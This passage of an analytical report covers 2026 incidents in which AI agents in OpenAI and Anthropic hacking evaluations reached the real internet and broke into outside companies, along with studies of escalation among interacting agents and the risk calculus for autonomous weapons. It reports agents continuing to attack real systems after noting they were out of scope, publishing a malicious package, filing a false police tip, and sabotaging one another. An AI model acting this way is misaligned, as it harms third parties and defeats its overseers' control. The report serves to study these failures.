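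As a result, there is good outside evidence of what the agents wrote and did in one week of July, but OpenAI's own account is the only public source on the missed warnings in May and June.

### Anthropic's open connections

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its model Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, all in test environments from an outside firm, Irregular. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

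In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company and attacked the real website instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an email account first, and tried several ways to get money for a phone number to open one before it found a provider that didn't require a number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The package was online for about an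 hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials it collected there to get further into the company's systems.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found that the company was unrelated to the test.

By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of these incidents dated from April.

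Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the count was incomplete. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first review missed a batch of transcripts, one of which showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into a third party's system in January. Anthropic discovered this in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other versions of Claude.

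| Case | Who was harmed | Was the agent told it was offline? | Safeguards switched off | Time to detection | Did anything persist or copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, a user of another service | OpenAI blocked its internet access and told it to use only one specified weakness | Filters for dangerous hacking, product instructions, review of risky actions, monitoring of reasoning | 11 days after agents regained internet access, with signs since May | Keys and code that later agents reused; no reported copying of weights |
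| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company | Yes, wrongly | Filters and monitoring against misuse | Up to about 16 weeks | No self-copying |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company; the package ran on 15 systems in all | Yes, wrongly | The same | Up to about 16 weeks | Package online for about an hour; no self-copying |
| Anthropic's research model | One company | Yes, wrongly | The same | Up to about 16 weeks | No self-copying |
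| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | One third party | Yes, wrongly | Cyber safeguards | About seven months | None reported |

The companies switched off these safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is reasonable only if the sandbox contains the models, and in these cases the sandbox was almost the only protection left.

### Agents that were allowed online

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report as an example of agents from another company improvising a message board.

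The other report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Someone has to rule out a false tip, and in a murder inquiry it could lead detectives to suspect an innocent person.

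Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. But some of the incidents happened during the company's everyday use of Claude, so the unusual conditions of a test cannot explain them all.

### Human error or a disposition to cross limits?

In July Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There is a strong case for this view, because a hacking test requires a model to attack something, and Anthropic set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. It also told Claude that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. Similarly, a professional hired to test a bank's security but given the wrong address would break into the wrong bank without intending to rob it.

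OpenAI also made mistakes that had little to do with its models' character. It gave agents impossible tasks, a shared login and enough computing power to keep trying for days, and its staff let the test continue after the alert in June. After the incident, the company measured how often a model attacked out-of-bounds systems during ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and instructions of OpenAI's public products. If these results hold, the behaviour depended heavily on conditions that people chose. Anthropic likewise says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

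One argument that the agents were disposed to cross limits is that some carried on after recognising that they had done so. A human tester who realises that they are in the wrong company's systems should stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company, and it never stopped. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, so they were not just using an open connection that they assumed was allowed. One then wrote that hacking an outside company was "outside intended scope", but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Two companies that train their models separately had similar incidents within a few months. The UK institute had intentionally allowed internet access.

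Anthropic moved some way towards this second view. By the end of August it no longer considered the incidents purely operational, and in a preliminary analysis it identified two faults in the models. These were motivated reasoning, in which the models interpreted signs of the real internet in whatever way let the test continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The fuller assessment in September also found that both had contributed, and SecurityWeek reports that Mythos 5's recklessness worried the company most.

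Claude reached the internet because of human error, but that does not explain why Opus 4.7 carried on. Human error alone is also a poor explanation for the OpenAI case. More hopefully, Anthropic's newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, though this was a single run and the model had already broken in.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that such a disposition might come from training in which models can earn rewards by cheating. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments that allowed this. In simulations that involved no real systems, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked third parties. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Production models train on a much wider mix of tasks, but the result fits OpenAI's finding that its own training had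 rewarded agents for getting round obstacles. The disposition may result from a human error made months earlier in the design of the training tasks.

If that is right, companies need to correct both the training and the tests. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable and to give the model instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. If somebody has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but a model that was told it had no access may conclude that whatever it finds is part of the test.

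### Could such agents have held out?

Before any of these incidents became public, METR had considered a more serious possibility, that AI agents could run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments of this kind, but it did not think the agents could sustain them against serious countermeasures.

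The events of July are broadly consistent with that. OpenAI had authorised the agents to run, but not to form a group with its own projects. The group lasted for days while nobody was trying to stop it. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, the agents there lost their access, and nothing in the two reports suggests they regained it. OpenAI took longer to clear its own systems, where agents had created 22 administrator accounts and used 311 storage areas for messages.

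The research model was newer than the agents METR had assessed, so the incident does not confirm the forecast for later models. It also did not test the hardest part of surviving a shutdown, which would have required an agent to move its weights to computers that OpenAI did not control. Agents have done this with smaller models in laboratories. The agents in this incident were trying to pass a test and had little reason to keep running after it ended.

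### Pauses in training

Both companies slowed down in response. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal hacking tests. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and stopped all work with it on 25 July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). At the end of August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run, and said the work on safeguards had caused significant costs and delays.

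OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. This pause was broader than the one in August and came two months after the company had begun to rebuild its defences.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes the changes it made afterward. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Such a system could have shortened the July shutdown, which took days after the alert. It would not have helped during the 11 days before the alert, because nobody knew there was anything to halt.

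## Simulations of automated forces and agents that react to one another

Once OpenAI knew what its agents were doing in July 2026, it could stop every copy, because they all ran on its computers. Nobody can stop the systems of two rival armies this way, because each army can switch off only its own. A commander who does so during a crisis leaves soldiers undefended. People could therefore lose control of an exchange between two systems even if both worked as designed.

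CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports fears that AI could start "flash wars" in this way. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, warned that people might lose control of escalation and struggle to end a war if combat became too fast for them to follow. No flash war has been recorded, so the evidence comes from automated markets, war games and groups of software agents.

### Two border defences that feed each other

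Suppose two countries, North and South, guard their border with automatic drones. North's system keeps three drones in the air for every two that its radar counts on the other side. South's system keeps only four for every five. Each takes 30 seconds to react. One evening North's radar mistakes a flock of birds for ten drones, and North launches 15. The birds fly off, but South's radar now detects 15 real drones, so South launches 12. North then increases its drones to 18, South increases its to 14, and so on.

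Each full exchange multiplies the numbers by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If South's system is also set to open fire when it counts more than 100 drones, it will fire 12 minutes after the birds appeared.

Testing either system by itself would not reveal the problem. Against ten intruders that never react, North's system launches 15 drones and stops, and South's launches eight and stops. Whether the numbers grow depends on the product of the two ratios, and each army knows only its own. They grow if the product is above 1, which is also the threshold for the reproduction number of a self-copying agent. If South launched three drones for every five intruders, the product would be 0.9 and the numbers would dwindle without anyone intervening.

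Slower reactions would give people time, but they would not stop the growth. If each system waited ten minutes instead of 30 seconds, South would open fire after four hours, and the two governments could telephone each other before then. A limit of 100 on North's drones would prevent the shooting.

### Two failures in automated trading

On 6 May 2010 a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Their value followed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other automated traders bought contracts and resold them, they added to that volume, so the program could sell faster.

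The selling algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts in 13 minutes. By then, outstanding orders to buy had fallen below 1% of their level at the start of the day. The price dropped 5% within four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the fall to ordinary shares.

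Kirilenko and colleagues examined trading in these contracts account by account and found that the fastest traders did not change how they bought and sold as prices fell. These traders and the slower middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. This is consistent with a failure caused by the interaction of systems that were each behaving normally. However, a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders, which US authorities said had contributed to the crash.

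An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and 23 minutes later they had almost returned to their starting level. In the share markets, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash, many of them on behalf of small investors. The exchanges cancelled these trades, which involved 286 securities according to the SEC, the American market regulator. People who had sold at half price got nothing back, because their trades fell short of the 60% threshold.

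Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 began inside one firm, so it is better evidence of how fast automated systems can cause harm than of how they interact. The firm had left a defective function in its trading software and then installed an update incorrectly. In 45 minutes the software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

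The pause in 2010 worked because a single exchange ran all the trading in those contracts and could halt everyone at once. No institution can do that to two armies, and nobody can undo a strike. So although the mechanism is real, the markets' quick recovery is a poor guide to how a military clash would end.

### RAND's game with automated forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame of a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had many autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda recounted the players' moves for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan.

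In the game, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, on the instructions of its AI. The American side could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China then began a submarine campaign that sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two countries responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at both fleets, which took casualties and withdrew.

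RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, misunderstanding and the belief that attacking a machine was a small step seem to have mattered at least as much. Automation did not always make things worse. China only watched when Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully automatic during an exercise.

Based on a single wargame, RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely when machines decide and people face the danger. In the game, Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge and put machines at the front, but this left China with the initiative. An army that wants to win may therefore reject the safer arrangement. The players had to imagine how future AI would behave, and different players might have reached a different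 outcome.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Later researchers replaced the human players with language models. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play every country in a simulated conflict. According to the magazine Discover, they used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which could take actions ranging from sending messages to launching a nuclear attack. Several models tended to escalate, but all the models tested are now generations old.

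In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose a public signal and an actual move from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

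Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's move with a more violent one, and only that model knew it was an accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated an already extreme move to the maximum. These two accidents come closest to loss of control, since GPT-5.2 had not chosen all-out war. But Payne set how often accidents happened and how far they could escalate a move, so the games can't show how likely such an outcome is.

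### Do the games measure the models or the rules?

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, expected results similar to Payne's but at first got the opposite. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their game differed from Payne's in both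 the aims and the form of the moves, and they don't know which difference explains why the models at first avoided war.

Panda and Reddie suspect that this behaviour comes from the training data, because strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat. They also object that games between models are not evidence of how human leaders would behave in a crisis. That is right, but the games are evidence of how the models behave, which matters if armies use models as advisers or let them run part of a defence.

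When the rules of the simulation change, models no longer almost always use nuclear weapons, but their objective and the framing of the scenario still strongly affect how far they escalate. This is not much comfort, because an army would normally give its system an objective, and often a deadline too.

Few studies compare models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers overlapped substantially with the experts' and looked nothing like random choices, but according to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human security council with an AI one in a single game about Taiwan. The AI produced long lists of recommendations that included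 evacuation and humanitarian aid, while the people concentrated on a few large decisions. So there is some evidence that models are more aggressive than experts, but it comes from outdated models.

None of these accounts reports harm to a state outside the conflict. Payne's games and those of League and Dawson had only two countries, and the cargo ship in RAND's game belonged to Japan, one of the participants. Adding a neutral country under the missiles' flight path would not have been difficult.

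### Agents with clashing orders

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the closest laboratory match to the border example. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they retaliated by disabling accounts, shutting down one another's processes and planting self-copying malicious code. Each agent's order was legitimate on its own, and the conflict arose from combining them.

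Anthropic ran this simulation 120 times for each model. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out of their accounts before backing down. The agent could reverse this by restoring access, but some military actions, such as sinking a ship, can't be reversed.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had eight jobs to complete. Groups running on a model called Sol completed six jobs on average. They averaged 7.25 when each agent received a different number, and about five when all agents received the same number. Giving each agent a different number also helped groups running on Gemini, but not those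 running on Haiku.

### Agents on the same side

Groups can also do harm that a single agent would have prevented, even when all the agents share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed. The agents worked either alone or in teams of one manager and eight programmers.

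The lone agents' software caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases, on average across five Claude models. After the researchers took into account whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the danger to patients and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. Each programmer finished its own part, but often no agent checked what the parts did together, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility.

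Stronger models were not reliably safer in teams. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task (59 points) but the smallest on a task about keeping misinformation out of news recommendations (3 points). Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. It worked best to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work.

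*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in 77 scenarios across four settings, with each agent serving a different user and the users sharing something scarce. In one setting, the users were researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent that served everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they could not. With some models, though not Opus 5, agents often shut down or cut back other users' jobs without asking.

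Communication did not always help. In a setting where agents booked urgent appointments at a clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, probably because they could already read shared notes on the patients. In another, agents placed a joint order, such as a group meal, and one user had a special request. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent had not received it before ordering. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

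### From office tasks to weapons

These results are most relevant to agents within a single army. One agent might detect vehicles, another classify them and a third assign drones to them. Each could do its part properly without any of them checking whether the vehicles are ambulances. The army could put one officer or agent in charge of that check, much as Srinivasan and colleagues did. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also had coordinators, but they organised the attack, so central direction helps only if the agent in charge is responsible for safety.

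Two enemies have no common manager, but they could still build a delay into their systems, as with the blocked checkout, so that a message to stand down arrives before the next launch. Such a delay is more dangerous for a missile battery than for a lunch order, because the battery may be destroyed while it waits.

The percentages do not apply to weapons, because the researchers chose conflicting goals, the agents were not under fire, and a missile battery generally doesn't run on a language model. The experiments can help identify faults to look for, but they don't show how common those faults would be in an army.

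A more direct test would connect two real defence systems in a simulator and measure how strongly each reacts to the other. Allies could do this with their own equipment, but rivals would have to show each other their rules for opening fire, which they have good reason to keep secret.

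## Whether harm to third parties could outweigh the benefits

Armies and AI companies have to decide whether to use these systems before anyone knows how often the systems would fail. They can still work out how high a failure rate the expected benefits would justify. That rate depends partly on whose losses they count, because the people who benefit are often not the ones at risk.

### What supporters hope to gain

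Several major military powers hesitate to restrict autonomous weapons because they expect a military advantage and possibly less harm to civilians, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, written by a former member of the US delegation to the Geneva talks on these weapons. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, the United States argued that software could reduce harm to civilians by disarming stray munitions, warning commanders about nearby civilians, predicting the effects of a strike and identifying targets more accurately. It added that an uncrewed vehicle could hold its fire for longer because it has no crew to protect.

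The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and do not have to protect themselves. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of nearly 1,800 soldiers and marines in Iraq, about a tenth of whom reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. The survey is good evidence that soldiers behave badly under stress, but it does not show that robots would behave better.

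Supporters also want weapons that keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, and defences that react faster than people can. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. In computer security, agents could find and repair flaws before intruders exploit them.

### What anyone has measured

Missile defence has the longest record, but early claims about it were far too generous. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot batteries had intercepted 41 of the 42 missiles they engaged. The US government's audit office later found strong evidence that they had destroyed the warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The true figure may have been higher, because nobody had collected enough data to tell what happened in most engagements. Patriots performed much better in the 2003 Iraq War, but they also shot down two allied planes.

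Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that jam-resistant automatic guidance had raised the share of Ukraine's small attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from nearly seven to about 1.3. This is a large benefit, if the figures hold up outside the units that supplied them. But a human had already picked the target, so the army gained this benefit without letting the software choose whom to attack.

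No army has published a comparison of civilian deaths from autonomous and human-directed attacks in similar conditions. The closest evidence concerns human error and remotely piloted drones. Larry Lewis, an American analyst with access to classified records, found that misidentification contributed to roughly half the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. Better recognition software could therefore save many lives. But he also found that, over one year, drone strikes there were about ten times as likely to harm civilians as strikes by crewed aircraft. People had expected drones to be more precise because they can watch a target for hours. Lewis and his co-author recommended better training for drone crews.

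The good record of older autonomous weapons doesn't settle whether the harm could outweigh the benefits either. The ICRC points out that armies mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. It adds that these weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime, because enemies try to hack and deceive them and they may interact unexpectedly with other weapons.

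To show that autonomy saves civilians, researchers would need the number of attacks, the harm they caused and a fair human baseline. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published this kind of comparison. Over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. Waymo did the study itself, but it had to report crashes to regulators, so outsiders could check much of it. Unlike weapons, its cars also do not usually face opponents who use decoys to fool them.

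Sending a machine instead of a crew protects that crew, but it is harder to say whether it reduces deaths over a whole war or several wars. Just Security reports that many states worry that autonomous weapons make it easier to start fighting. Nobody has measured this effect, but an army that loses half as many soldiers per battle would lose just as many overall if it fought twice as often.

The evidence for defensive software is somewhat better. In a contest that the US research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In IBM's 2025 survey of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, those that used AI and automation extensively in security resolved a breach 80 days sooner and saved $1.9 million on average. But IBM sells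 such products, and companies that buy them may also be better run in other ways. None of these benefits requires software that can move to other people's machines.

### When is a release worth the risk?

Suppose a release brings a benefit *B*, and there is a probability *p* that the system escapes control and causes a loss *L*. The expected gain is *B* − *pL*, so the release is worthwhile only if:

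*p* < *B*/*L*

If *B* is $10 million and *L* is $10 billion, roughly the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya, the chance of an escape must be below 1 in 1,000. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent trials without an escape, by the 3/*n* rule.

| Loss from an escape | Highest acceptable chance, if the benefit is $10 million | Clean trials needed |
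|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The number of trials is cautious because the upper bound on *p*, rather than the best estimate, must fall below the threshold. Someone who initially thinks every value of *p* is equally likely would have a best estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean trials, which reaches 1 in 1,000 after 998 trials. Someone with good reason to think the system is safe, such as a physical limit on its range, would need even fewer.

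The trials are also hard to run. If the true chance of escape is 1 in 1,000, 3,000 trials in which the system could escape will produce three escapes on average. Testers therefore have to contain the system, but tighter containment makes the trial less like a release. This problem arose in the hacking tests of 2026, when agents that were supposed to be in a sandbox attacked real companies.

*B* should include only the benefit that the risky version adds over the next best option. If a frozen gun already provides $9.5 million of the $10 million benefit, letting the gun learn adds only $500,000, and the acceptable chance of a $10 billion loss falls to 1 in 20,000. Supporters of learning weapons cannot count every missile that a Phalanx has shot down as a benefit of learning. But a country under attack could reasonably count the lives it would lose by waiting for a safer version.

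The rule doesn't always favour caution. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems in about one in 23,500 runs, by the company's first count. If the company learned something worth $100 (an invented figure) from each run, the benefits would outweigh the harm as long as the average break-in cost outsiders less than about $2.35 million. The known break-ins probably cost much less.

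### Losses with no clear upper limit

The calculation becomes much less stable when nobody knows how large *L* could be. Suppose half of all escapes cost $1 million, a quarter $10 million, an eighth $100 million, a sixteenth $1 billion and the remaining sixteenth $10 billion. The average loss is then about $700 million, and a $10 million benefit would justify up to a 1.4% chance of escape.

Now suppose that half of that last sixteenth of escapes still cost $10 billion, but a quarter cost $100 billion and a quarter cost $1 trillion. The average loss rises to about $17.6 billion, and the acceptable chance of escape falls to about 1 in 1,760. The other fifteen-sixteenths of escapes are the same as before. A regulator who had watched a dozen escapes could easily have seen none of the $100 billion or $1 trillion cases, which account for most of the average loss.

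Some cyber losses seem to follow a pattern like this. In 2010 Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette studied how many people's personal data each breach had exposed. They found that the number of very large breaches fell so slowly with size that the distribution had no finite average. The true average must be finite, since a breach cannot affect more people than exist. But the average of past losses in such data tends to keep rising as larger cases occur, so it is a poor estimate of future losses.

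Treating human extinction as an infinite loss doesn't help, because it rules out any release with a chance above zero of causing extinction, however small the chance and however useful the system. It would also rule out many ordinary things that might conceivably contribute to extinction, perhaps including the decision not to release a defensive system. Most people who worry about extreme losses therefore use a very large finite number, or set a maximum acceptable probability without putting a value on the outcome. They have to choose that number or maximum by judgement, because the formula doesn't provide it.

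Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by capping the possible loss, *L*. A drone with one small warhead and a half-hour battery can do terrible harm, but it can't do a trillion dollars' worth in a single flight unless it sets off something larger, such as a war. An agent that can make working copies of itself has no comparable cap. Limiting *L* is therefore probably more useful than trying to estimate a very small *p*.

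### When one party gains and others lose

A company that releases an agent receives the benefit but may pay only a small part of any loss. If it expects to pay 1% of a $10 billion loss, its own cost is $100 million, and a $10 million benefit will tempt it to accept a 1 in 10 chance of escape. For society, the threshold is still 1 in 1,000. Even a careful, honest company can calculate its own interests correctly and still accept a hundred times too much risk.

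Competition also makes the release of a dangerous system more likely, because one developer who wrongly judges it safe can release it even if all the others judge it correctly. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers assess a dangerous system independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will release it.

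Making the responsible party pay would bring its interests closer to everyone else's. States already agreed to this in the Space Liability Convention of 1972, under which a state that launches an object must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. The case was relatively easy because everyone knew whose satellite it was. Victims of a drifting mine or a self-copying agent often do not know who is responsible, and a small developer could go bankrupt long before it had paid for damage on the scale of NotPetya.

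Compensation also does not settle whether it was fair to impose the risk. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to their advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but most benefit from being allowed to drive. By this standard, it matters whether the third party benefits. Estonia might accept some danger from stray Ukrainian drones because it considers Ukraine's defence important for its own security, but Hugging Face got nothing from OpenAI's attempt to measure how well its own models could hack.

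### What commanders have to weigh

The legal test differs from both the break-even rule and Hansson's standard. When commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage, they cannot count money the army saves or anything the developers learn from the attack. The law also sets no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage, so two honest commanders may disagree about the same strike.

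It is unclear what counts as one attack when a weapon is autonomous. Suppose a commander launches a system that can strike ten times. She expects nine strikes to destroy ammunition trucks without hurting civilians, and one to kill four civilians beside a truck of little value. If the whole operation is one attack, the military value of destroying the nine trucks might outweigh the four deaths. If each strike is a separate attack, the one that kills civilians may well be unlawful, and she has to find a way to prevent it. The ICRC takes the second view and holds that each attack begins when a human activates the system, but it acknowledges that others disagree.

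A remote chance of an enormous loss is hard to weigh in this comparison, because commanders have to consider the harm they expect, and few would say they expect a one-in-a-million disaster.

### Duties to neutral states and people at peace

Commanders cannot weigh military advantage against the rights of a neutral state in the same way. Hague Convention V of 1907 makes neutral territory inviolable, even if a route across it would be useful. Many lawyers accept an exception if the neutral state fails to stop the enemy from using its territory. Estonia and other nearby states that arm Ukraine are not neutral in the traditional sense. But they are not fighting, and other states still have no right to send weapons through their airspace.

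A state may try to excuse a stray drone as an accident. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles recognise *force majeure* as an excuse, meaning an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes it impossible to comply with the law. The commentary mentions bad weather that pushes a state's aircraft into another country, and jamming can have much the same effect. But a state cannot use this excuse if it accepted the risk, and an army that keeps launching drones into heavy jamming would struggle to deny that it did.

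States have paid for such mistakes before. On 1 April 1944, American bombers on their way to Germany got lost and bombed Schaffhausen in neutral Switzerland, killing 40 people. The United States paid 4 million dollars that year, and in 1949 it agreed to pay about 62 million Swiss francs for this and other wartime damage to Switzerland. The payments did not depend on whether the bombing campaign against Germany had been worthwhile.

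The rules for police in peacetime are stricter still. A soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger, but Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. The group doubts that an autonomous weapon could meet these conditions, because it could not talk a frightened person into putting down a knife and might mistake fear of the machine for a threat. In 2019, the UN Human Rights Committee recommended that states not develop or use such weapons unless they can establish that the use respects the right to life.

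Human Rights Watch also thinks software is unlikely ever to read people as well as people do. Similar forecasts about technology have often been wrong, but the legal point does not depend on this one, because a police force would have to show, before using the software, that it could make these judgements.

Ordinary national law mostly governs harm from an agent that spreads in peacetime. A new European Union directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to private property and lost personal data. A company whose servers an agent broke into would have to rely on other laws.

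### New rules or existing law

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, want states to agree on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In August 2026 they repeated an earlier appeal and warned that the risks had intensified, as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would restrict the rest. It argues that bans work best when states agree on them before armies come to depend on a weapon. Its main precedent is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, which states agreed before such lasers were in wide use.

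The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asks for a rule that limits the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It adds that weapons built to attack people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

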